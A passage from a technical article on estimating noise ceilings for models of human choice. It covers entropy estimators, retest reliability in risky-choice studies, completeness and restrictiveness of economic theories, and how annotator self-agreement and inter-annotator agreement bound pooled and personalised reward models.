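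The Miller–Madow correction adds 1/(2N) nats for each observed option beyond the first, where N is the number of answers. *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems*, a review of 21 estimators, describes it as a good remedy when samples are only slightly too small. The physicist Peter Grassberger proposed a better one in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*. His method replaces the logarithms with two sequences of numbers. If a person chooses an option n times out of N, and the sum runs over the options chosen at least once, the estimate in nats is

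ψ(N) − (1/N) × sum of n·G(n)

Here ψ(N) is −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). G(1) is −1.270 and G(2) is 0.730. For later even numbers, G(4) is G(2) + 2/3, G(6) is G(4) + 2/5, G(8) is G(6) + 2/7, and so on. For each odd number from 3 upwards, G has the same value as for the even number before it.

Three tosses of a fair coin, whose true entropy is one bit per toss, show how the methods differ. All three match a quarter of the time, and they split two to one otherwise.

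| Estimate (bits) | All three match | Two to one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 0 | 0.918 | 0.689 |
| Miller–Madow | 0 | 1.159 | 0.869 |
| Grassberger | 0.279 | 1.240 | 1.000 |

Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, confirmed the first and last averages by simulating 100 million sets of three tosses. No coin can have an entropy of 1.240 bits, since the maximum for two options is one bit. This overestimate offsets the underestimates from sets in which the coin looks more predictable than it is. Researchers should therefore average the estimates over comparisons before interpreting them, and shouldn't cap individual values at one bit, because that would bring the bias back.

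The correction is exact for a fair coin but not for lopsided choices. With ten answers to each comparison in the running example, the estimates average 0.622 bits using observed frequencies, 0.678 using Miller–Madow and 0.685 using Grassberger, while the true value is 0.699. The 0.622 is below 0.647, the lower bound from a single repeat. Most of Grassberger's remaining error comes from the clear comparisons, where people pick the less popular reply only once in 20 answers. The error becomes negligible when the expected number of choices for each option is about five, which would take 100 answers for those comparisons. With only two answers per comparison, Grassberger's estimate averages 0.490 bits, so the bounds from a single repeat are the better choice.

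No correction can remove the bias entirely unless the probabilities are known in advance. *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (2008) adds that reducing the bias usually increases the variance. In an example from Grassberger's later paper, which uses a 75–25 choice, a setting that removed the bias for pairs of answers made the estimates very unstable for sets of 100 answers.

Another approach pools the comparisons instead of correcting them one at a time. Suppose someone tosses thousands of coins twice each and finds that a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and half land one of each. Tian and colleagues point out that nearly all the coins must then be fair, so even a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair. Their method estimates the averages of p, p² and higher powers across all items, then searches for a distribution of p that reproduces them. With t answers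 per item, the method's error shrinks as 1/t, compared with 1/√t for observed frequencies. The average entropy over the recovered distribution estimates the ceiling. The proof requires roughly nine times as many items for each extra answer per item, which is impractical for ten answers, but Tian and colleagues report good results on real data from politics and sport.

In a preference study with a few thousand comparisons, it is sensible to stop at the averages of d² and d⁴. In the running example, these averages bound the entropy between 0.682 and 0.703 bits, so the Miller–Madow estimate from ten answers falls outside the range derived from four.

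### An entropy ceiling in use

Researchers who model perception have used entropy in this way to judge how complete their models are. In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, participants received visual and bodily cues to the direction they were moving. They judged whether the two cues had a common cause in one task, and whether the bodily motion was left or right in another. The researchers scored each model's fit on a scale from 0% for chance to 100% for the estimated entropy of the participants' responses.

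On the common-cause task, the best models reached about 76% of the achievable improvement, compared with 14% for a model that gave the same answer with constant probability. Comparing the models only with each other would have hidden the remaining quarter. On the left–right task, the leading models reached about 97%, but they included three different accounts of how people combine the cues, and the data were not enough to distinguish them. A model close to the ceiling predicts well for the situations tested, but another with a different mechanism may predict just as well. Fitting the tasks jointly gave a top score of about 91% and favored the account in which people apply a fixed threshold to the difference between the cues.

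This kind of ceiling requires grouping responses that share the same p. In *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, participants used three keys to travel between locations on a grid, and the researchers grouped the key presses by route and position into between 405 and 1,377 groups. They warn that their estimator assumes stable behavior within each group. Participants were learning, although their performance did stabilize. Pooling early and late choices makes people look noisier than they were at either time, so the ceiling is too low and a model that tracks the learning could exceed it.

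### Reporting the gap

A model's shortfall is clearest as the ceiling minus its held-out log-likelihood, in bits or nats per choice, because the total over a test set grows with the number of choices. The overconfident model scores −0.827 bits per choice. With one repeat and self-agreement known exactly, its shortfall can be bounded between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per choice. The true value is 0.13.

A gap in nats also limits the error in the predicted probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, which Topsøe refines, implies that D(p, m) is at least 2(p − m)². If the gap is g nats, the root-mean-square error in the predicted probabilities is therefore at most √(g/2), so a gap of 0.02 nats means an error of at most 10 percentage points. Researchers should use the upper end of the gap's range for this calculation.

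For squared error no inequality is necessary. The gap is the average of (p − m)², so its square root is the error itself:

root-mean-square error = √(squared error − (1 − A)/2)

This gives 12 percentage points for the overconfident model and 22 for the timid one. The calculation requires only the model's predictions and one repeat of each choice. It is most precise when researchers score the model on the same repeat pairs they use for the floor, because some of the chance variation cancels. For the overconfident model, the standard error is then about a third smaller than it would be if they scored the model on a separate set of the same size.

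Sampling error is often larger than the uncertainty about the spread of p. With 300 independent repeat pairs and observed self-agreement of 67.7%, the 95% interval for self-agreement is about 62% to 73%. This widens the possible range of average entropy from 0.65–0.73 bits to 0.54–0.81 bits. About 2,100 pairs would reduce the sampling error to ±0.04 bits, where 0.04 is half the width of the range that would remain if self-agreement were known exactly. If each person contributes many pairs, the interval should come from resampling people, since pairs from one person tend to resemble each other.

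Many papers would convert the gap into a percentage of the distance from chance to the ceiling, which is completeness with a coin flip as the baseline. This percentage is easy to read, but its denominator depends on the uncertain ceiling. For the overconfident model, the true figure is 57%. With one repeat and no sampling error, it could be anywhere from 49% to 63%. The sampling error from having only 300 repeat pairs widens that range to between 38% and 93%, even if the model's own score is known exactly. An interval that reflects only uncertainty in the model's score would miss nearly all of this uncertainty. Researchers should recalculate the percentage at both ends of the ceiling's interval and report the gap in bits beside it.

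The percentage also changes with the metric. The overconfident model covers 100% of the distance on accuracy, 84% on squared error and 57% on log-likelihood. The timid model covers 100%, 45% and 39%. A claim that a reward model has achieved some percentage of what is possible therefore means little without the metric.

If a model's log-likelihood exceeds the ceiling of −2(1 − A) bits per choice by more than sampling error can explain, the ceiling is wrong for that test set. For example, people may have answered the repeats less carefully than the original questions, or the repeated comparisons may have been harder than those in the test.

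## Ceilings for aggregate choice rates: the case of risky choice

Many studies predict the share of people who choose an option rather than each person's choice. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual choices, so a model can predict these rates far more closely than it can predict any one person. The remaining noise depends on the number of people. If 60% of a population would accept a gamble, the rate in a sample of 25 typically differs from that figure by about 10 percentage points, and the rate in a sample of 100 by about five. A ceiling for aggregate rates therefore applies only to a particular sample size, and recruiting more people raises it.

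### Reliability and the square-root rule

Suppose researchers measure the choice rates for a set of problems twice. Each measured rate is the true rate plus a random error, and the errors in the two rounds are independent and equally large on average. Let V be the variance of the true rates across problems and N the variance of the errors. The correlation between the two rounds, which psychologists call reliability, is

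r = V / (V + N)

A perfect model predicts the true rates exactly, so only one round's errors weaken its correlation with that round:

correlation of a perfect model with one round = √(V / (V + N)) = √r

This is why Spearman's correction has a square root. If the two rounds correlate at 0.85, a perfect model would correlate with either of them at 0.92. One round would explain 72% of the variance in the other, and the perfect model would explain 85%.

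The same difference is starker in squared error. As with individual choices, predicting one round from the other gives an expected error of 2N, twice the N expected from a perfect model. A good model should therefore beat a retest, by up to a factor of two.

### A retest of 60 gambles

Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, treated the retest as closer to a limit. They took 60 problems from a 2010 tournament in which teams competed to predict how often people choose gambles. Each problem offers a sure amount or a gamble with two possible payoffs. In one, people choose between 9.90 for certain and an even chance of 13.40 or 3.80.

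Each participant answered a random 30 of the problems in the first week. In the second week, they answered half of those again, mixed with 15 new problems, and in the third week they answered the other half again with the remaining 15. In one experiment, 58 people read descriptions of the payoffs and their probabilities. In the other, 47 people learned from experience by pressing two buttons to sample payoffs as often as they liked, then made one choice that counted.

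For the described gambles, the rates at which people took the risk on the first and second occasions correlated at 0.85, with a mean squared difference of 0.0116. Several published models had matched people's choices more closely than that. The tournament's winner, a logistic regression, had reached a correlation of 0.92 on the problems used to fit it and 0.94 on a new set, and a later model called BEAST had reached 0.95 on other data. Sifar and Srivastava concluded that such models are over-precise. They suggested 0.85 as a reasonable benchmark for a realistic model, and suspected that models that exceeded it had adapted to quirks of particular datasets.

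The square-root rule undermines that inference. With a retest correlation of 0.85, a perfect model would reach 0.92, so a score of 0.90 is no sign of overfitting. Sifar and Srivastava's own illustration makes the point. If 20% of people take a gamble on Monday and 80% on Friday, they note, the best prediction is 50%, with a squared error of 0.09 on each day. But using Monday's rate to predict Friday's gives a squared error of 0.36, so the best model beats the retest by a factor of four. (The factor is four and not two because 50% is the best choice only in hindsight, with both results known.)

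They also prove that a model's very high correlation with one session must drop in another. If two sessions correlate at 0.85 and a model correlates with one of them at 0.98, its correlation with the other cannot exceed 0.94. The proof is correct, but 0.98 is already well above 0.92, so a model that reached it would almost certainly have fitted the first session's noise. The proof doesn't count against a model that scores between 0.85 and 0.92.

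The scores of 0.92 to 0.95 also don't come from the same data as the retest. The tournament's published rates are all multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with 20 people answering each problem. With that many people, sampling noise would limit a perfect model to a correlation of about 0.93 on the first set of problems. With 60 problems, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.02, so the winner's scores are about what an excellent model would get. In the later tournaments, each person faced the same problem several times, which makes the rates less noisy and the ceiling higher.

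### What the retest measured

The figure of 0.85 depends heavily on how many people took part. About 29 people answered each problem in the first week, and the same people answered it again later. A person changes the rate only by switching, which happens with probability 1 − A, where A is self-agreement. If switches in the two directions are equally common, the expected squared difference between the two rates is

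(1 − A) / n

where n is the number of people. Sifar and Srivastava report individual consistency as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.32, which corresponds to self-agreement of about 66% for someone who takes the gamble half the time. With 29 people, the formula then gives 0.34/29, or 0.0117. The observed value was 0.0116.

Random switching by individuals can therefore account for essentially all of the difference between sessions. With 290 people per problem, the retest correlation would have been about 0.98, even with each person no more consistent. A limit on how well theories can predict human behavior should not rise from 0.85 to 0.98 because the experimenters recruited more students.

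The square-root rule needs an adjustment here too. Because the same people answered twice, the retest doesn't capture the chance variation due to which 29 people saw a problem. That variation also limits how well a model that receives only the gamble can predict the choice rates. Accounting for it, using an estimate from the published rates, lowers the ceiling for such a model from 0.92 to roughly 0.9.

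One of the paper's findings holds despite these objections. When Sifar and Srivastava fitted models to one session and used them to predict the other, none clearly beat the retest benchmark. The logistic regression achieved correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, on average no better than the retest. Prospect theory, which lets people misjudge probabilities and value money nonlinearly, achieved 0.71 and 0.78. But the logistic regression's squared error was 0.011, and a perfect model given only the gambles would have had an error of about 0.0076, so there is some room for improvement.

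Sifar and Srivastava also point out that the logistic regression did much better, with a correlation of 0.93 and a squared error of 0.004, when they fitted and tested it on everyone's first answers to all 60 problems. They attribute its worse performance on the separate sessions to overfitting. Overfitting probably explains some of the difference, but the first answers came from 58 people per problem, while each separate session had only 29. Halving the number of people doubles the sampling variance, which by itself adds nearly 0.004 to the squared error, about half of the increase.

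The paper's historical comparison has a similar flaw. Sifar and Srivastava fitted 16 models, from expected value onwards, to the tournament data and tested them on their own participants' first answers. Even the oldest models came close to 0.85, and later ones barely improved on them. Sifar and Srivastava concluded that simple theories already explain nearly everything at the aggregate level. However, the ceiling with 58 people per problem was about 0.94. The two groups also had different preferences. In one problem, 10% of the tournament's participants preferred a gamble to a sure loss of 6.40, compared with 59% of the new participants. Across all 60 problems, the two groups' rates correlate at 0.81. The logistic regression fitted to the tournament group predicted the new group's rates at 0.83, slightly better than the tournament group's own rates did, probably because fitting a model smooths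 out some of the noise.

The results for individuals are more informative. People's earlier choices agreed with their later ones at a kappa of 0.32. Prospect theory's predictions agreed with individual choices at 0.22 in the tournament data, and at 0.08 to 0.13 when Sifar and Srivastava tested it across sessions. People differ in ways that can't be predicted from the gamble alone, and even one noisy earlier choice carries information about those differences. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that individual choices could be predicted considerably better, and this conclusion doesn't depend on treating the retest as a ceiling.

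In the experiment with sampled payoffs, the retest correlation was 0.89 and kappa was 0.33. A simple model, in which people draw a few samples and pick the option with the higher average, predicted one session from the other with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.86. Sifar and Srivastava call this model close to optimal, but the square-root rule puts the ceiling at up to 0.94. When a person saw samples with nearly the same difference in average payoff on both occasions, kappa rose to between 0.73 and 0.78. Much of the apparently random switching was therefore a response to different samples, which a model could use if researchers recorded them.

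### Completeness and the lookup table

Economists have a more direct way to estimate the best achievable error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, write completeness, the share of the possible improvement on a naive rule that a model achieves, as

(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

where E is the expected error on new data.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate E_best with a lookup table that has one row for each distinct problem. They divide the data into ten parts, fill the table using nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this for each part. Each row holds the average response to that problem when the measure is squared error, and the most common response when it is accuracy. The table does not restrict how the answers to different problems relate to each other, so with unlimited data no rule using the same inputs could predict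 better.

With limited data, the averages in the table are themselves noisy. If every row holds n independent responses, the table's expected squared error is

E_best × (1 + 1/n)

With one response per row, the error is twice the best achievable. A retest gives the same factor of two, because predicting one session from another amounts to using a lookup table with one response per row. With 10 responses per row, the error is 10% above the best achievable, and with 100 it is 1% above.

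Even 1% can matter if the naive rule is already close to the best one. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. They had about 22,000 sequences, or roughly 170 for each of the 128 possible openings. The lookup table's squared error was 0.2441, compared with 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance of heads. With only a tenth of the data, the table's error was 0.2592, worse than the naive rule's. Based on the formula, the best achievable error is probably closer to 0.2425, which would cut the completeness of the best existing model from 14% to 11%.

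The table below gives the main results. In the lottery data, 179 Swiss students gave 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. A valuation, or certainty equivalent, is the smallest sure amount a person would accept in place of the lottery. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payoff. Expected utility, the standard economic theory, allows that twice the money may not be worth twice as much to a person, but assumes that people don't misjudge probabilities. In the games, two players each choose one of three actions, and the model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason.

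| Task and model | Naive error | Model error | Lookup-table error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games in which no action is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games whose best joint outcome needs an action the model rules out | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
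| Games with one clearly best reply to random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Invented coin flips, best existing model | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Raw errors would be misleading in several of these rows. The games model makes fewer mistakes in the second group of games than in the first, but play in the second group is also more predictable, so the model's completeness is about the same in both. Prospect theory has a large squared error, but nearly all of it comes from people valuing the same lottery differently.

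The coin-flip models are the clearest case of missing structure, because they assume that people expect streaks to reverse, which is true but leaves out most of the pattern. A table that recorded only how many of the first seven flips were heads achieved 59% of the possible improvement, and one with only flips four to seven achieved 36%. Comparing tables with fewer inputs can show researchers where to look for the pattern a model misses.

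Fudenberg and colleagues also measured how much an extra input could improve predictions. They sorted the students into three groups by how they valued five of the lotteries, then predicted how held-out students valued the other 45. The lookup table's error was 55.45 with groups and 65.58 without, and prospect theory remained about 95% complete. Grouping could therefore reduce error much more than any change to prospect theory's formula.

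Lookup tables work when experimenters choose a few dozen problems and collect many answers to each. They are of little use for most reward-model training data, because few people judge each comparison and new comparisons aren't in the table. Liang makes the same point about observational data in economics, where researchers use flexible learned models instead.

The choice of naive rule also affects the score. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, analysed the 25 lotteries from the Swiss experiment that offered only gains. Expected utility is 62% complete when the naive rule is the midpoint between the two prizes, but the same errors give 24% when the naive rule is the lottery's average payoff. Prospect theory falls only from 97% to 95%, because a model near the ceiling scores well against any naive rule. For models further from the ceiling, a completeness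 score means little unless the naive rule is reported with it.

### Two verdicts on prospect theory

Prospect theory has been estimated to be 95% complete, and neural networks, including one trained on about 13,000 gambles, have cut its error by nearly half. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different prediction problems. Sifar and Srivastava, however, call such a large improvement on a nearly complete theory a "paradox of excess predictability" and see it as further evidence of overfitting.

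The most important difference is that Fudenberg and colleagues predicted each student's valuation, whereas the neural networks predicted the share of people who chose an option. In the Swiss data, a perfect model of individual valuations would have a squared error of about 65.2, and prospect theory's is 67.4, so no model could reduce that error by more than about 3%. If the target were instead the average valuation of each lottery by about 178 students, the noise would be divided by 178, to less than 0.4, but prospect theory's own error of about 2.2 would remain. The total would be about 2.6, and a perfect model could remove more than four fifths of it. Prospect theory therefore appears to have much more room for improvement when the same data are averaged.

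Completeness avoids most of this problem because it subtracts the noise from both the numerator and the denominator. In this example it would be about 94% for either target. Percentage reductions in raw error don't subtract the noise, so the 5% of achievable improvement that prospect theory left in one study isn't comparable to a 50% reduction in raw error in another.

The tasks and samples differed too. The Swiss students valued one lottery at a time, each with two possible prizes. In the recent tournaments, people chose between two options, answered each problem repeatedly in one sitting and, after the first few trials, saw what they had won and what the other option would have paid. Prospect theory doesn't explain how people learn from such feedback, and some of the machine-learning models used inputs that researchers had designed for this kind of task. Fifty similar lotteries are also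 a narrow test of a theory. Thousands of varied ones may include many that the theory predicts badly, and may provide enough data for a neural network to learn what those lotteries have in common.

Liang reviews many studies and finds the same divide. Economic models are nearly as accurate as flexible algorithms at predicting valuations of lotteries with two or three prizes, choices when two or three outcomes are equally likely, and average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They are far less accurate than the algorithms for lotteries with unknown probabilities, many games, and choices between pairs of lotteries. Nobody has found a rule that separates the two groups. In one repeated game, a leading model of learning was only about 30% complete. Researchers examined which inputs the better algorithm relied on and found that players sorted their actions into two classes and avoided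 repeating a class. With that tendency added, the economic model predicted as well as the algorithm.

### Would the model have fitted anything?

A high completeness score can mean that a model describes people well, or that it is flexible enough to describe almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a measure, restrictiveness, to distinguish these cases. They generate random data that obey a few basic conditions, for example that people value a lottery more when its prizes or its chance of the larger prize increase. They fit the model to each random dataset and divide its error by a naive rule's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A model that fits every random dataset perfectly scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1.

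For the 25 lotteries with gains, prospect theory's restrictiveness is only 0.29, which means it is on average 71% complete on random data, compared with 95% on real data. This version has only three adjustable parameters, one for the curve that describes how people value money and two for how they distort probabilities. Simpler versions fix one or more of them.

| Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
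|---|---|---|
| Money curve and both probability parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
| Money curve and one probability parameter | 84% | 0.43 |
| Both probability parameters | 91% | 0.49 |
| Money curve only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

The version with only the two probability parameters seems to offer the best trade-off. Its completeness is four points lower, but it rules out considerably more. It also beats the other two-parameter version on both measures, which shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility.

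Restrictiveness depends on the problems as well as the model. For lotteries with three prizes, prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.50, so a good fit there would be more impressive. The games model is much more restrictive than prospect theory because it fits most random patterns of play badly. Its success on real play is therefore better evidence that it captures something about how people reason. Restrictiveness also depends on how researchers draw the random data, and small changes to the distribution moved prospect theory's score between 0.17 and 0.41. A neural reward model would probably have very low restrictiveness however the data were drawn, so predictive performance near the noise ceiling would reveal little about how people choose.

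Fitting a model's parameters to the same population it must predict raises its completeness. Einsiedler removes that advantage by drawing parameters from the range of published estimates. Prospect theory's completeness on gains then falls from 97% to 64%, and expected utility's from 62% to 52%. On losses, prospect theory does worse than predicting the midpoint. These figures somewhat understate how well the theories predict, because Einsiedler averages the errors from many random parameter draws, whereas a forecaster would more sensibly average the predictions. When Einsiedler draws prospect theory's parameters evenly from their whole permitted range, single draws have an average completeness of −50%, but their average prediction is 81% complete.

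Completeness and restrictiveness often favor different models, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave the trade-off to the researcher. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines the two in a single score, the length of a model's description of the data. This length is the model's negative log-likelihood plus a penalty that grows with the range of datasets the model could have fitted. Completeness is redefined as the share of the possible shortening that a model achieves, and the estimated entropy of the responses sets the limit. This limit is biased when entropy is estimated from small samples. An error in it would not change the ranking of models, however, because the limit is the same for all of them.

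Cueva's simulations show that choosing models by held-out prediction can select the wrong one. He generated valuations from expected utility and compared it with a rival theory that also had two parameters but could fit many more patterns. Cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data, identified expected utility as the source in 68% of the simulations, and two standard criteria that count parameters did so in 48%. The compression score did so in 99%, and on the Swiss lottery data it ranked simpler models of distorted probabilities above fuller versions of prospect theory.

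A model's completeness in one dataset is also a poor guide to how it will perform in another. Liang describes a comparison in which Isaiah Andrews and colleagues trained models of risky choice in one setting and tested them in another. Flexible algorithms beat the economic models within a setting but did worse in new settings that used different lotteries.

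## Disagreement between annotators and what it limits

Researchers who collect judgments from several people usually report inter-annotator agreement, the share of comparisons on which two different people choose the same option. This figure doesn't limit how well a model can do, though many researchers treat it as if it did, and it can't replace self-agreement. Comparing the two figures shows how much a model could gain from knowing who is choosing.

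### Agreeing with oneself and with others

Suppose a large population could judge one comparison, and each person has their own choice probability, p. Let p̄ be the average of p over the population. Two people drawn at random both pick the first reply with probability p̄² and both pick the other with probability (1 − p̄)². Writing B for inter-annotator agreement,

B = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

Self-agreement, A, is the average over people of p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting the first from the second gives

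A − B = 2 × (average of p² − p̄²) = 2 × variance of p across people

The same identity holds for a whole test set when both sides are averaged over comparisons. It also holds for a small fixed panel of n people if the variance is calculated with n − 1 in the denominator.

On average, people can't agree with others more often than with themselves, because a variance can't be negative. If they appear to do so in a dataset, and chance can't explain it, something is wrong with the measurements.

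Self-agreement (A) is 0.85 and inter-annotator agreement (B) is 0.70, so the variance of p is half the difference, or 0.075. A pooled reward model makes the same prediction for everyone, and its best prediction is p̄. This gives it a Brier floor, the lowest possible squared error, of (1 − B)/2, or 0.15. A personalised reward model also takes the annotator's identity as input, so its floor is (1 − A)/2, or 0.075. Identifying the annotator could therefore halve the lowest achievable error.

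Inter-annotator agreement alone can't reveal this. The table below keeps it at 0.70 and varies self-agreement.

| Self-agreement | Variance of p across people | Pooled Brier floor | Personalised Brier floor | Pooled accuracy ceiling | Personalised accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 70–82% | 70–82% |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 70–82% | 85–92% |
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 70–82% | 100% |

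In the first row, everyone has the same tastes but chooses inconsistently, while in the last, everyone is perfectly consistent but people want different things. A dataset with one judgment per person per comparison looks the same in both cases.

The accuracy ranges come from the earlier formula. For the pooled model, which doesn't know who is choosing, the formula uses inter-annotator agreement (B) in place of self-agreement (A). This gives the lower end of the pooled model's range, which self-agreement couldn't provide.

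Estimating the variance takes a fair number of repeats. With 300 independent repeat pairs and B known precisely, the 95% interval for a variance of 0.075 is about 0.055 to 0.095. Both kinds of agreement should be measured on the same comparisons, because repeat answers to some questions, such as moral and safety ratings, can be particularly unstable.

### Pooled and personalised reward models

If a pooled reward model has a squared error of 0.16 in the example above, it is 0.01 above the pooled floor, so its predictions typically miss the population's choice rates by 10 percentage points. The gap from the personalised floor is 0.085, which would suggest an error of 29 points. Most of that gap comes from differences between people, and no pooled model could close that part, however large the model or its training set. Developers who use self-agreement to judge a pooled model will therefore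 overestimate how much the model has failed to learn about the replies.

A personalised model can easily do worse than a pooled one. Its squared error is 0.075 plus the average of (p − m)², so it beats the best pooled model only if its estimates of each person's probabilities are off by less than 27 points (root-mean-square). A model with only a handful of choices from each person may not be that accurate. It is safer to start from the pooled prediction and move away from it as a person's choices accumulate.

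The possible gain in log-likelihood is less certain. If we apply the entropy bounds to both kinds of agreement, knowing the chooser would increase it by between 0.19 and 0.39 bits per choice.

A model that pools annotators gives two replies equal scores whether everyone is indifferent between them or half the population strongly prefers one and half the other. The difference matters when developers train an assistant, because adapting to each user could improve its replies a lot in the second case but not in the first.

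### The supposed cap on model performance

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the origin of the idea that agreement between annotators caps machine performance. They and a professional literature search service looked separately for language processing papers that stated it. They quote six, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source, and neither search found one.

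The search service then looked for counterexamples, starting from about 100 papers, and found six that together reported 20 systems scoring above inter-annotator agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in courtroom testimony and spotting misplaced stress in the German of French speakers. Median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.836.

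These figures don't show how often models beat inter-annotator agreement, because the service selected the papers for having done so. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise, since scores and agreement were strongly correlated among the 20 systems (0.81). That argument is weak, because even randomly paired scores and agreement levels would be correlated if someone kept only the pairs in which the score was higher. Most of the comparisons are also between a system's F1 score and a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. F1 combines the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and the two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. Still, one sound counterexample is enough to disprove a cap, and simulations can provide one without these complications.

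Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes. Each item had one feature, x, and each annotator independently put it in the first class with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Both annotators labelled 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. Richie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the combined training labels and compared its predictions with each annotator's test labels.

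Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.35 between the model and the annotators and 0.16 among the annotators. Because the true probabilities are known here, the noise ceiling can be calculated. It is 67.5% accuracy, or a kappa of 0.35, and the model reached it. Anyone who took inter-annotator agreement as the limit would have concluded that the model's kappa was about twice the highest possible value.

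The two annotators in this simulation follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling the test items twice. Richie and colleagues point out that the result therefore also applies to self-agreement.

Their second experiment was more realistic. They gave the annotators opposite biases towards one class, made their choices more consistent, and let them use a second feature that the model didn't have. They also tested a version of the model that sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities. They ran 400 simulations of each of the 54 combinations, and the model beat inter-annotator agreement in 46 of those combinations.

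Seven of the eight failures involved the model that answered at random. When the model always named the more likely class, it failed in only one of 27 combinations, where the hidden feature mattered most and the annotators were unbiased and highly consistent. The success rate means little, because Richie and colleagues chose the ranges of these settings. In practice, models often miss far more structure than these did and score well below inter-annotator agreement.

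Treating agreement between annotators as a ceiling can lead researchers to build new datasets before they need them. Richie and colleagues say that SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity, was created partly because models had reached inter-annotator agreement on older datasets. Those datasets may still have been able to distinguish better models from worse ones.

### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

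Suppose every annotator is perfectly consistent but departs from the majority view on a different, random 20% of comparisons. Two annotators agree when both follow the majority or both depart from it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that has learned the majority view agrees with each annotator 80% of the time. Agreement between annotators is lower because both of them sometimes depart from the majority, while the model never does.

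Biases have the same effect. In the second simulation, one annotator leaned towards the first class and the other leaned away from it. The model learned a compromise, which was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. Larger differences between the annotators therefore increased the model's lead.

Inter-annotator agreement is the lowest value the pooled accuracy ceiling could have. Barring sampling error, a pooled model that scores below it must be missing structure in the choices. A model that reaches it may still be far below the ceiling.

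Agreement between annotators does limit their own accuracy if there is a correct answer that nobody has observed. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that annotators' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with their own labels. The proof assumes that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. With a large panel and 70% agreement, the annotators could be right at most 84% of the time on average. A model may be more accurate than that, and Xu and colleagues use the bound to identify such models. The theorem is of little use for preferences, where there may be no correct answer beyond what each person wants.

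### Scoring against majority votes

Many test sets record only the majority verdict for each item, which raises the ceiling because a majority verdict is more predictable than one person's. If the choice probabilities in the running example (0.95, 0.75 and 0.5) are averages over the population, the pooled accuracy ceiling depends on how many votes determine each label.

| Votes per label | Accuracy ceiling |
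|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% |
| 3 | 77.9% |
| 5 | 79.8% |
| 9 | 81.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.3% |

A model that matches 78% of three-vote majorities has reached the ceiling for predicting those majorities, which is higher than the ceiling for predicting single votes. Extra votes make clear and leaning comparisons more predictable, but not toss-ups, where the majority is random.

Discarding contested items has a larger effect. If researchers collected three votes per comparison in the running example and kept only the unanimous ones, they would keep about half of the data and the ceiling would rise to 90.9%. A reward model's accuracy on such a test set is a poor guide to how often the model would predict a new person's choice on an unfiltered set.

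### Predicting the tenth person from the other nine

When several people judge each comparison, researchers can directly estimate lower and upper bounds on the pooled ceiling. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter. They divided the participants into ten groups of ten and gave each group its own set of sentence pairs. They tested how well nine language models, from tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, predicted the choices.

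The lower bound was how often each person's choice matched the majority of the other nine in the group. The upper bound was how often it matched the majority of all ten, including their own choice. No rule that makes one prediction per sentence pair can match more of the ten choices than the majority of all ten does.

As with one person's repeated answers, leaving each choice out of the majority vote that predicts it makes the estimated ceiling slightly too low, and including it makes the estimate too high. In groups of ten, these two bounds differ only because of five-to-five splits. If six or more people choose the same sentence, both methods match exactly those people. If the group splits evenly, each person's nine companions favor the other sentence by five to four, so the leave-one-out prediction is wrong for all ten. The vote of all ten is tied, so predicting either sentence matches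 half of them. The bounds therefore differ by half the share of five-to-five splits.

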